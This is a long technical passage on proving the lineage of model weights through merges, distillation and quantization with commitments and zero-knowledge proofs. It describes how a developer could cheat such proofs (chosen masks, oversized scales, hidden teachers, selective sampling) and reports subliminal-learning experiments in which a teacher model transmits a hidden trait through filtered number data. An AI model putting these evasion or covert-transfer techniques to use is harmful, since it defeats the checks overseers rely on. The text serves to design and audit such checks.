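where λ controls the strength of the change. They also subtract vectors to weaken a behaviour. After fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, they subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that aggressive use of this method often makes a model less fluent.

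Adding vectors can make parents cancel each other out. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, reduce this interference by keeping only the largest k percent of entries in each vector, by absolute size, and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, TIES adds up the trimmed entries τ'i and takes the sign of the sum. The merged weight is then

Wout = W0 + λ × (mean of the nonzero τ'i that have this sign).

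Here is the calculation for four weights, keeping the larger half of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics vector | 6 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Code vector | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Mathematics, trimmed | 6 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Code, trimmed | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Sign of the sum | + | − | none | + |
| TIES result | 6 | −5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plain average of the vectors | 3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 5 |

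DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, thins out each task vector at random before another rule combines them. For every entry it draws a number m, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and calculates

τ' = (1 − m) × τ / (1 − p).

At p = 0.9, about nine in ten entries become zero and the survivors grow tenfold, so each entry keeps its value on average.

### A stage with several parents

The statement for a merge is

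Wout = F(W0, W1, …, Wn; λ, s),

where F is the merging rule, λ stands for the coefficients and s for any randomness. The record needs a commitment to every model in this list, and the reader checks a boundary for each. Proof-carrying data, described earlier, can fold all the parents' proofs into one.

For a merge by task arithmetic, the statement should include the base, C0, which is easy to omit because it is already an ancestor of every parent. The base cancels out in a weighted average, but it usually doesn't in task arithmetic, where its coefficient is 1 − nλ. With three parents and λ = 0.4, the merged model contains −0.2 times the base. If the statement left out C0, the company could use any weights in its place.

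Parent models usually need a common base for a merge to work. Yadav and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from the same base share part of their training path, whereas averaging networks trained entirely separately can ruin their accuracy. A reader can confirm the common base by finding the same C0 in each parent's history.

The number of histories grows quickly. In one test, Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public checkpoints for task vectors that would improve their own models. A merge of five such checkpoints has five histories, any of which may include further merges. The record should also show each parent's coefficient. In the toxicity example, a reader who saw only the list of parents would think the developer had added a model trained on toxic comments, when the developer had subtracted it.

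*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes a similarly structured record for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model, each on its own data. Trainers publish commitments to their models in a directed graph, where new models build on selected parent models. A program on the ledger flags anyone who resubmits an old model to avoid training.

### Checking an average with additive commitments

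Some commitments allow a reader to add the committed values without seeing them. A Pedersen commitment to a number w with randomness r is

C = g^w × h^r,

where g and h are public. Multiplying two such commitments gives g^(w1 + w2) × h^(r1 + r2), which is a commitment to the sum. To commit to many weights at once, the prover uses a separate g for each.

If two models have integer weights (5, 8) and (3, 9), committed with randomness 4 and 7, the product of the commitments is a commitment to the summed weights (8, 17) with randomness 11. Anyone can calculate this product from the two public commitments, so the addition step of the merge needs no new proof.

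The average, however, is (4, 8.5), and 8.5 is not an integer. Dividing inside a finite field doesn't help. In a field of 101 numbers, half of 17 is 59, since 2 × 59 = 118, which wraps around to 17. The company therefore has to declare a rounding rule and prove that it followed it. If it rounds down, it commits to the result (4, 8) and the remainders (0, 1), and the reader checks that

commitment to the sum = (commitment to the result)² × commitment to the remainders.

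The company also proves that each remainder is 0 or 1 and that each result is below 50. Without the limit of 50, it could claim a result of 59 with remainder 0. Rounding up would give (4, 9) and is just as reasonable, but the rounding rule has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the company could choose whether to round up or down for each odd sum among 8 billion weights.

Differences are no harder to handle than sums, because dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference. Namazi and colleagues already prove, layer by layer, that committed differences are correct. This is sufficient for task arithmetic, though not for a training stage. Public coefficients add little work. For λ = 0.4, the company multiplies the equation through by five and proves that it holds up to a small remainder. To keep λ secret, the company must also prove the multiplication by λ.

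KZG and IPA polynomial commitments are additive, as are all those that Artemis (Lycklama and colleagues) can use. The parent models must share the same public parameters, number format and order of weights; otherwise, the company first needs equality proofs. File hashes are not additive. This limits *BioBind* (2026), a design for biometric login, when it adds an encrypted record to an existing block, because nobody can calculate the block's new hash from the hash of the added record. Its ledger accepts the addition if enough committee members sign it, but in a lineage record this approval would count only as a signed claim.

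The closest published system is probably *zkFL*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023). It guards against a dishonest server in federated learning, which might drop or replace some of the updates it is supposed to add up. Each client signs a Pedersen commitment to its update, and the server proves that its total is the sum of the committed updates. For an image classifier with 23.5 million weights, the proof took about 55 minutes to generate and roughly half as long to check. At the same rate per weight, generating a proof for a model with 8 billion weights would take about 13 days. Much of this work looks avoidable for a lineage record, since readers can multiply the commitments themselves to check the sum. *zkFL* also proves a sum rather than an average, so it doesn't cover rounding.

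Proving a merge in zero knowledge does not keep the parent models' weights secret if the company publishes the merged weights. If the merge averaged two parents, anyone who has the merged weights and one parent can calculate the other, up to rounding error.

### Selection, signs and random masks

Proving a TIES merge takes more than checking addition. The company has to show that it kept the largest entries of each task vector. It can commit to a threshold and prove that every kept entry is at least that large, every dropped entry is no larger, and the number kept is correct, which avoids sorting 8 billion numbers inside the proof. If several entries equal the threshold, a declared rule must decide between them. Finding the sign of each sum takes another comparison per weight. The number of parents in each mean also varies, so the proof has to cover that division and its rounding.

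With two parents, this comes to 16 billion comparisons of size and 8 billion of sign. Each comparison, like each ReLU in the training proofs, takes more work to prove than an addition. A TIES merge should still be easier to prove than a long training run, because it goes through the weights only once.

DARE needs few comparisons but a lot of randomness. If the company could pick the mask freely, it could choose any 800 million of the 8 billion differences and multiply each by ten. To prevent this, it should commit to the parents, p and λ before a randomness beacon determines the seed, as with training seeds, and prove that the mask was generated from that seed.

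The mask can matter a lot for a single weight. Dropping 90 percent of the entries gives each one a random error with a standard deviation three times its own size, according to a formula in *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026). These errors often average out across a layer, and Yu and colleagues reported that they could remove 90 or even 99 percent of the differences with little loss. However, *What a Weight Update Buys* finds that the method already fails at 90 percent for some fine-tuned models. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compares different masks on a small decision model with four specialist parents. In one setting without the rescaling step, two masks changed general accuracy by 0.1 and 0.3 points, and both kept 22 percent of the specialists' gains. Average scores like these may hardly depend on the seed, but they wouldn't show whether a company had searched for a mask with one particular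 effect.

Some merging rules do need data. Fisher merging, which Yadav and colleagues use for comparison, gives every weight in every parent its own importance F, calculated from gradients on training examples:

Wout = (F1 × W1 + … + Fn × Wn) / (F1 + … + Fn).

A proof of this rule must include a data commitment and the backward pass, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving training. If the company could supply the importance numbers without proving them, it could set each merged weight anywhere between the parents' values.

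### What a valid merge proof leaves open

An unproved parent can let a company pass off a competitor's model as a merge involving its own. In the toy lineage, the company's own weights were (3, 3) and the competitor's were (6, 0). The company can commit to the weights (9, −3), list them as a parent of unknown origin, and truthfully prove that the average of (3, 3) and (9, −3) is (6, 0), which is the competitor's model. This is harder when the unknown parent has a small coefficient in the merge. If it counted for only 1 percent, its weights would have to be (303, −297), and a proof that every parent's weights lie in an ordinary range would rule that out.

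Without a lineage record, the owner of an original model needs other evidence that somebody merged it. *MergePrint* (2024) offers fingerprints that are designed to survive merging and that the owner can look for in the merged model's answers. Finding one supports a claim of ownership but does not prove which coefficients the merge used or identify the other parents. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey, notes that there is still a need for a robust method of detecting whether an original model has been merged.

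A merge proof also doesn't show how the company chose the parents and coefficients. Because merging is so fast, the company can try thousands of combinations and prove only the best one. Ilharco and colleagues chose among the 427 checkpoints using held-out validation data, and average accuracy rose from 78.1 to 78.6 percent. The proof would look the same if a company chose using the test questions behind its published score. With the same random errors as in the earlier example of saved checkpoints, the top scorer among 427 equally good candidates would score about 3 points too high on average.

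A company could avoid the search by registering a fixed recipe. Yadav and colleagues tested one that keeps the top 20 percent of entries and sets λ to 1. It scored 4.2 points lower than tuned settings on one language model and matched them on one of the image models. The company could also commit to the validation data and search procedure beforehand and prove the evaluations, but this would take much more computation.

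A merged model can behave in a way that none of its parents did. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights (2, 0) or (0, 2), it outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (1, 1), and the network then outputs every input unchanged. New behavior can be useful in large models, and Yu and colleagues report merged models that outperform all their parents on some tests.

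Unwanted behaviour can also pass from a parent into the merged model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this by merging the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models. It varied the merging coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested the merged models on ToxiGen for toxic text and WMDP for hazardous knowledge. As the base's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen fell and then settled around the base models' level, roughly 43 to 60 percent. WMDP scores stayed almost flat, at 60 to 62 percent for Qwen.

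The paper argues that any such merge is at least as safe as the base alone, and that it adds no new risk because the base is already public. Measurements on two models and two benchmarks are consistent with this, but the tiny network shows that averaging does not guarantee it. The result is also less reassuring for users who expect the merged model to be as safe as the instruction-tuned one. If the record listed the base as a direct parent, along with its coefficient, these users would at least know to test for a loss of safety.

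### Pruning, stacking and folding

Developers also edit weights directly in other ways, and each edit needs its own edge in the record.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, often those below a certain size. The proof needs the same threshold comparisons as the trimming step in TIES. It also needs a commitment to the data if the rule ranks weights by their effect on sample inputs. The developer must also record whether they pruned the weights themselves or the weights' differences from a base model. Pruning the differences makes the base a second parent. Yu and colleagues could remove 90 percent of the differences with little loss of performance, but removing only 10 percent of the fine-tuned weights could bring performance close to zero.

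Stacking copies whole layers from one or more models into a deeper one, without doing any arithmetic on the weights. For example, a developer could put layers 9 to 32 of one model on top of layers 1 to 24 of another to get a 48-layer model. If all three models use Merkle trees with a separate branch for each layer, the reader can check the copying by using a declared list of which layer went where to match up the branch hashes. For secret models, the developer would use hiding commitments and equality proofs instead, because plain hashes would reveal which models share a layer. Even a perfect copy may work badly at the join, where layer 9 now receives the output of a different model's layer 24. If the developer trains the stacked model further to repair this, the record needs another stage.

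Folding adds a low-rank adapter to its base:

Wout = W + c × BA,

where c is the declared scaling factor. Additive commitments are not enough here, because BA is a product of two matrices that may both be secret. The proof can avoid calculating the whole product by checking the equation on a random vector x:

(Wout − W)x = c × B(Ax).

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, calculating BA takes about 268 million multiplications, while the check takes about 17 million. If the developer rounds the folded weights to 16 bits, the proof must also cover the rounding of all 16.8 million weights.

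A developer who merges two adapters must declare whether the merge took place before or after multiplying each adapter's B and A matrices. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately generally gives a different model from averaging the products BA.

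## What happens to the record when a model is distilled from another?

Suppose the company in the running example sends its supervised fine-tuning questions to another company's model and trains W0 on the replies, instead of paying people to write the example answers. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. None of the teacher's weights enter the student, so the weight commitments lead back from W1 only to W0. A reader could check every boundary and find no trace of the teacher.

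### Learning from text or from probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. A student can learn from the drawn tokens or from the probabilities. Learning from the tokens is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. To learn from the probabilities, the student minimizes

−Σ pT(x) × ln pS(x)

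at each position, where pT(x) and pS(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher gives the three tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Training on the teacher's probabilities changes the student's scores by the difference between the two sets, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, times the learning rate. If the student is instead trained on a single token drawn from the teacher, and it is the first one, the changes are +0.5, −0.2 and −0.3 times the learning rate. The second token's score falls although it should rise. Over many draws, however, the changes average out to the same +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. Text therefore carries the same information with more noise, so a developer can distil a model without access to its internals.

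Text is also much easier to commit to than the teacher's full probabilities. For 800,000 answers of 512 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, those would take 82 terabytes at 16 bits per probability. A developer might avoid storing them by running the teacher during training. The teacher is then an input to the training stage, like the reference model in preference training, and the statement needs a commitment to the teacher's weights.

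### The teacher as a parent of the dataset

When the student learns from text, the teacher can finish its work before training starts. The record can show this as a separate edge that produces the dataset:

D = G(T, X, s),

where T stands for the teacher's weights, X for everything it received, including any instructions placed before the questions, and s for the sampling settings and random seeds. The reader checks that the commitment to D is the same string as the data commitment in the student's training statement. As with reference models and graders, a reader who wants to know what shaped W1 also has to trace D back to T.

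Developers usually clean the teacher model's answers before training on them. If each answer has its own leaf in a Merkle tree, readers can confirm that the developer only deleted answers, because the remaining leaves still match. Changing one word of an answer changes its leaf, so the developer has to declare the edit and prove it.

### Evidence that the teacher wrote the data

The best evidence is a proof of inference for each answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer from its input. Making one requires the teacher's weights, so the company can do it itself only if the teacher is open. Otherwise the company depends on the teacher's operator, who must also have published a commitment to T.

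An operator who doesn't want to produce a proof can sign the answers instead, as Garg and colleagues suggest. One signature on the root of a Merkle tree covers the whole dataset. Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E already do something similar for images, automatically attaching C2PA records that mark them as synthetic, according to Balan and colleagues. Plain text loses such a record when someone copies only the words.

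A signature also doesn't show which model ran. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's own model, and displayed the replies as Kimi's. It counts almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. If this is true, a customer who distilled Kimi through that service could have trained on Claude's text without knowing it, and Moonshot's signature would have wrongly confirmed Kimi as the teacher. Hardware attestation could expose such a substitution if it covers the loaded weights and shows that the answers came from them.

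The weakest evidence is the student developer's own statement, which can be wrong even if the developer is honest. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes "transfer stations", which resell access to American models to users in China. Some charge for a leading model but send the requests to a cheaper one, and some sell their users' transcripts for distillation. A developer who buys those transcripts has little way of knowing which model wrote them.

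One dataset can contain answers with all these kinds of support, so the record should state the evidence for each answer or group of answers.

### What 800,000 proofs would take

Suppose the teacher has 13 billion weights and the company trains on 800,000 of its answers, each 512 tokens long. For a model and text of this size, zkLLMPoT takes 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation it covers. Proving the answers one after another would take

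800,000 × 131 seconds ≈ 105 million seconds ≈ 3.3 years.

This only indicates the scale, because Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on one A100 GPU, using synthetic numbers in place of real weights, and added up the results. Their system proves a model's loss on a text, which doesn't show that the model wrote it, since text typed by a person also has a loss. To show that the teacher wrote an answer, the proof must also check that each token follows from the probabilities and the committed seed. Because the system works with a whole-number copy of the weights, the teacher would have to use that copy to write its answers.

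Longer answers would add the most work. In the tests on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time, and the work of proving it grows with the square of the text's length. An answer of 8,192 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that writes out its reasoning, needs 256 times as much softmax work as one of 512 tokens.

The answers don't depend on each other, though, so different machines can prove them at the same time. A thousand GPUs would finish the 800,000 proofs in 29 hours. The total is still about 29,000 GPU-hours, or $58,000 at an assumed price of $2 per hour. Without recursive composition, the proofs would take up about 14 terabytes, even at the roughly 17 megabytes per proof that Liang and colleagues report for the smaller models.

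Sampling reduces the work much further. The company commits to the dataset, a randomness beacon then selects 300 answers, and whoever holds the teacher's weights proves only those. This takes 11 hours on one GPU. If one percent of the answers did not come from the teacher, the sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 80 of the 800,000 answers came from elsewhere, the chance is 3 percent.

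Spot checks are safer for the answers used in distillation than for the steps of a training run, where one unchecked false step can replace the whole model. An unchecked false answer affects only one training example, although a few dozen well-chosen ones might still affect the model.

### Influence that filtering may miss

Experiments on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues (2025) are a reason to require that the record include the teacher, even when a company has inspected the teacher's answers and removed everything objectionable. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes them, the researchers instructed a teacher to display a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and then gave it an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982. The resulting data never mentioned cats. A student fine-tuned only on this data sometimes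 acquired the trait anyway, answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it. Searching a list of numbers for references to cats would not have helped, so the record should keep the edge from the teacher even after the data is filtered.

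In this experiment, the trait came from the instructions, not the teacher's weights. A commitment to only the weights and the visible numbers would have omitted the cause, so X should include the instructions.

It is unsettled how widely the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If that is right, a reader judging the risk needs to know whether the student's training stage used LoRA, which the declared procedure would show. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models. For the same reason, outsiders can't check whether the explanation also applies to the GPT models.

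### Undisclosed distillation

A company can also hide the teacher model. It commits to the teacher's answers as if its own staff had written them, trains on them and proves every step. The proof is still valid because it covers what the company did with the data, not who wrote it.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Earlier that month, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and others of large-scale distillation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek,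 'distilled' Claude* (2026).

In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In the letter, which Music Business Worldwide quotes in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on the company. In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese laboratories and gave higher figures.

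| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | not given | no count; allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors |
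| MiniMax | not given | no count; allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added. An exchange is also not the same as a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its counts come from its own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. It attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account metadata, behaviour patterns and information from unnamed industry partners. On September 8, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations, naming six Chinese companies in an alert about the systematic extraction of American models, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*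 (2026).

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June allegation against Alibaba for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment at the time. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who saw the accusations as an attempt to curb China's technological progress and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the violation of its terms. Tian's argument therefore leaves open whether the alleged extraction took place.

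A weight lineage proving every update between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 would not show whether Claude's text had helped to train Kimi. Proving Kimi's own training would not show this either without evidence of who wrote the data. A data commitment would still be useful if a court later ordered a developer to open it, because the developer could not replace the dataset after the accusation. An expert could then compare the dataset with the teacher operator's logs, though an exact comparison might miss paraphrased answers.

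No cryptographic proof can show that a text was written without a model's help. If an answer comes without evidence of its author, the record should list the author as unknown.

### Selected answers and earlier checkpoints

Several models can help produce synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model or program. One may write the questions, another may answer them and a third may grade the answers. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi used Claude in all three roles. The record should list each model as a parent of the dataset, along with its role.

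Grading matters especially in rejection sampling, where the developer draws several answers to each question and keeps only those that pass a test. The resulting dataset can misrepresent the teacher even if every answer has a valid proof of inference. Suppose a teacher recommends a certain product in one percent of its answers. A developer who keeps drawing until the product appears needs 100 attempts per question on average, and ends up with a dataset in which the teacher wrote every answer and every answer recommends the product.

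To prevent this, the developer can commit to the selection rule and the number of attempts, take the seeds from a beacon, and prove the discarded answers as well as the kept ones. With eight attempts per question, the proving time in the example above would rise from 3.3 years to about 27.

In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the same lineage. For example, the company might use W3 to generate solutions to programming tasks, keep the correct ones and fine-tune a fresh copy of W0 on them. This is the easiest case to provide evidence for, because the record already contains the commitment to W3 and the company has the weights it needs for the proofs.

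However, the record must give each checkpoint its own node. If it used product names, a model that learned from its previous version would appear as its own parent. For example, Cursor's engineers could have built Composer 2.5 by training Kimi K2.5 again, this time on Composer 2's answers. Readers could distinguish this from training Kimi K2.5 without those answers only if the record showed where the training data came from.

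## Can quantization and format conversion be proved?

The company in the running example rarely serves the exact file that training produced. It converts W3 into a format its serving software can load and rounds the weights to make the file smaller. This involves no training, but it changes the bytes, so the converted file has a new hash. A reader who has only the two hashes can't tell whether the company converted W3 or replaced it with a different model.

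### Changes that leave the weights alone

| Change | What the conversion program does | Do the values change? |
|---|---|---|
| Names and order | renames the matrices and lists them in a different order | no |
| Sharding | splits a 16-gigabyte file into several smaller ones | no |
| Fused matrices | stacks matrices that process the same input, so that the GPU can multiply once | no |
| Tied embeddings | stores a matrix that the model uses for both input and output once instead of twice | no |
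| Wider precision | writes 16-bit numbers as 32-bit numbers | no |
| Narrower precision | rounds to 16, 8 or 4 bits | usually |

A canonical form removes every difference in this table except the last. The company splits fused matrices, sorts all matrices by an agreed name, writes every number at 32 bits and ignores file boundaries. It lists a tied matrix once and notes both uses, because later training would update a tied matrix as a single matrix but would update two copies separately. Any version of the same weights then gives the same commitment. If the weights are secret, the company needs the equality proof described earlier.

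In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers with the program llama.cpp. For one model, they converted the developer's checkpoint to 16-bit GGUF and got exactly the published file. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so a hash of the whole file would have changed. When they recreated quantized files, they compared only the weights, matrix by matrix, because the quantization program writes a file path from the local computer into the metadata. Even comparing only the weights was sometimes too strict. When a quantized block contains only zeros, its scale is zero and any code gives the right value, so a canonical form has to specify which code to use, because two types of processor wrote different ones.

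### Rounding to the nearest level

Quantization gives each block of weights a scale and replaces each weight with a small whole number, the code. The serving program multiplies the two to get an approximate weight. For b bits, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, give the basic rule as

scale = largest absolute weight / (2^(b−1) − 1).

At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so if the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the scale is 0.1. Dividing a weight of 0.234 by the scale gives 2.34, which rounds to a code of 2. The serving program reads that code as 0.2.

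The proof can avoid the division. A code is the nearest one if

2 × |weight − scale × code| ≤ scale.

In thousandths, this is 2 × |234 − 100 × 2| = 68, which is at most 100. Code 3 gives 132, so it fails. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving that a model is fair, uses a similar check on quantized values. It looks numbers up in a public table to show that they lie within the permitted range.

A weight of 0.25 passes with both 2 and 3, so the procedure also needs a rule for ties. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use a condition that leaves only one answer for positive numbers:

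2 × weight + scale = 2 × scale × code + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2 × scale.

For 0.25, the left side is 600, so code 3 leaves a remainder of 0 and passes, while code 2 leaves 200 and fails. Negative weights need a corresponding rule.

Proving the codes isn't enough if the company can choose the scale. With a scale of 1, the weight 0.234 gets code 0, and the check still passes, since 2 × |234 − 1,000 × 0| = 468 is less than 1,000. Every weight in the block with an absolute value below 0.5 becomes zero. A company could set most of a layer to zero this way and still have a valid rounding proof. It therefore also has to prove that 0.7 occurs in the block, that no weight there is larger in absolute value, and that 7 times the scale equals 0.7. When the division by 7 isn't exact, the scale needs its own rounding rule.

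With blocks of 32 weights, W3 requires 8 billion rounding checks, about as many comparisons to find the largest weight in each block, and 250 million scales. Like a TIES merge, the conversion goes through the weights only once, so proving it should take far less work than proving a training run. The components for such a proof exist, but there seems to be no published proof of the 4-bit conversion of a whole language model. Some systems don't prove this step. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), participants commit to their models only after quantizing them, so the commitment has no link to the full-precision weights.

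### Two commitments and a random check

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a simpler link as part of a blockchain design. The trainer publishes a hash of the 4-bit model and the Merkle root of the 32-bit model. A random draw later selects one block of the 32-bit model, about 10 megabytes, which the trainer must reveal. Verifiers compare this block with the 4-bit version, allowing for rounding. They also check that the 4-bit model predicts a small set of examples better than its predecessor did.

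Orlicki acknowledges that checking a single block is unlikely to expose a careful forgery. At 32 bits, a model with 8 billion weights has about 3,200 blocks, so verifiers who check one at random would catch a change to a single block only about once in 3,200 tries. As with distilled answers, a sample of about 300 would probably catch a change to one percent of the blocks, but the company would then have to disclose nearly a tenth of the model. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would have to use a zero-knowledge proof instead. The verifiers must also recalculate the scales, because a check that simply tolerates rounding error would accept the oversized scale described above.

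### Methods that use data or training

Many developers use calibration, which means running the model on sample texts to find which rounding errors matter most. GPTQ, a common method, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each error. Suppose two weights of 0.14 always receive the same input, and the scale is 0.1. Rounding each to the nearest level gives a total of 0.2 instead of 0.28. A simplified version of GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.1 and adds the error of 0.04 to the second, making it 0.18, which rounds to 0.2. The total of 0.3 is closer to 0.28, but the second code now fails the nearest-level check for the original weight. The result also depends on the order, since processing the second weight first gives 0.2 and 0.1.

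The statement for GPTQ therefore needs a commitment to the sample texts, the order of the weights, and the calculation that spreads the errors. The proof has to cover running the texts through the model. Liang and colleagues' timings imply 131 seconds per text for a model with 13 billion weights, so 128 texts would take 4.7 hours, not counting the error calculation. AWQ, another common method, uses sample texts to find the inputs that matter most and rescales the weights attached to them before rounding. Its proof must cover how the company chose the scaling factors, because the company could otherwise use them in the same way as a freely chosen scale.

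Quantization-aware training uses rounded weights in every forward pass while updating a full-precision copy. It is a training stage, so proving it requires a proof of training that includes this rounding, followed by a proof of the final rounding.

### Repeating the conversion

When both files are public, readers can run the conversion again and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 qualified. None recorded the software environment in which the publisher had made the files, so none met Liu and Tsai's standard for an independent check.

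They then tried to recreate eight quantized files from four of these repositories, but the published descriptions were enough to recreate only one. After they added two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. One detail was the recipe, which states how many bits each matrix gets. The publisher had kept some matrices at higher precision, although a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single format.

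The other was a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 rounds to 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 leaves 0. If the processor rounds only at the end, it gets 0.01. The quantizer for GGUF's 4-bit formats searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block, and even a small rounding difference can change which scale it picks. Switching the setting off made the two types of processor agree on all four formats in a separate test, and perplexity rose by a negligible 0.06 percent. The eighth file came from an older version of the software, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it.

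Liu and Tsai recalculated all 186 sets of calibration statistics from the same texts with the stated software version, and none matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005 percent, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of 335 matrices. A publisher should therefore supply the statistics it used and record their hash. Others can then repeat the rounding, but they must rely on a signed claim about where the statistics came from. Liu and Tsai did not test GPTQ or AWQ, and they expect that methods like these, which run on GPUs, may need hardware attestation instead.

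### The proved checkpoint may not be the one that ran

So far, the starting point has been W3 as the GPUs produced it, but many training proofs end with slightly different weights. Proof systems usually replace the GPUs' floating-point numbers with whole numbers and a fixed scale factor, as *ZKTorch* (2025) explains. If the company fine-tunes on GPUs and then repeats the run in fixed-point arithmetic to prove it, it has two sets of weights. The proof covers the second set, but the company may want to serve the first.

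Rounding the first set to fixed point doesn't make it match the second, because the two runs rounded differently at every step. Small differences matter even for a single calculation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that floating-point discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs for neural networks.

Proofs of inference can add a third set, since they often quantize the model differently from proofs of training. Balan and colleagues also point out that proofs of inference often start from a version of the model already translated into the proof system's arithmetic. The user then has to trust that the translation is faithful.

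One remedy is to train in the arithmetic of the proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do this in ZKAudit, and hash the same weights in the proofs of training and inference. The choice of precision is a compromise because higher precision takes longer to prove. For an image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2^12 and 328 seconds with 2^15. Rounding to the nearest number instead of always rounding down improved accuracy by up to 11 percent, since small updates are otherwise lost. This remedy doesn't cover W0 if the laboratory has already trained it in floating point. The company would then have to declare the conversion of W0 to fixed point as a separate stage.

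Proving the floating-point operations directly would avoid the translation but takes far more work. Yoon and colleagues compared the two approaches for the main matrix multiplications in one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. For a single token, the integer arithmetic took 95 seconds to prove. They estimated that floating point would take 33.9 hours, extrapolating from a small part of the calculation. The pretraining design described earlier, which has not been built, is meant to make native floating-point proofs practical by checking only samples.

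A third approach accepts a small difference and proves a limit on it. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical method in which both the prover and the verifier round their numbers. An honest prover always succeeds if the claimed result is within a distance Δ0 of the exact one. If the distance exceeds a larger limit Δ, every prover fails with high probability. There is no guarantee between the two limits.

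For a lineage record, this would let the company commit to the weights its GPUs actually produced. But the method needs more precision as the calculation gets deeper, and a training run is very deep. It also covers only additions and multiplications, so functions such as softmax would need approximations. A dishonest company could still manipulate the calculation within the allowed numerical error. Liu and Tsai changed a model's next word in two test sentences with edits small enough to evade all of their statistical tests for tampering.

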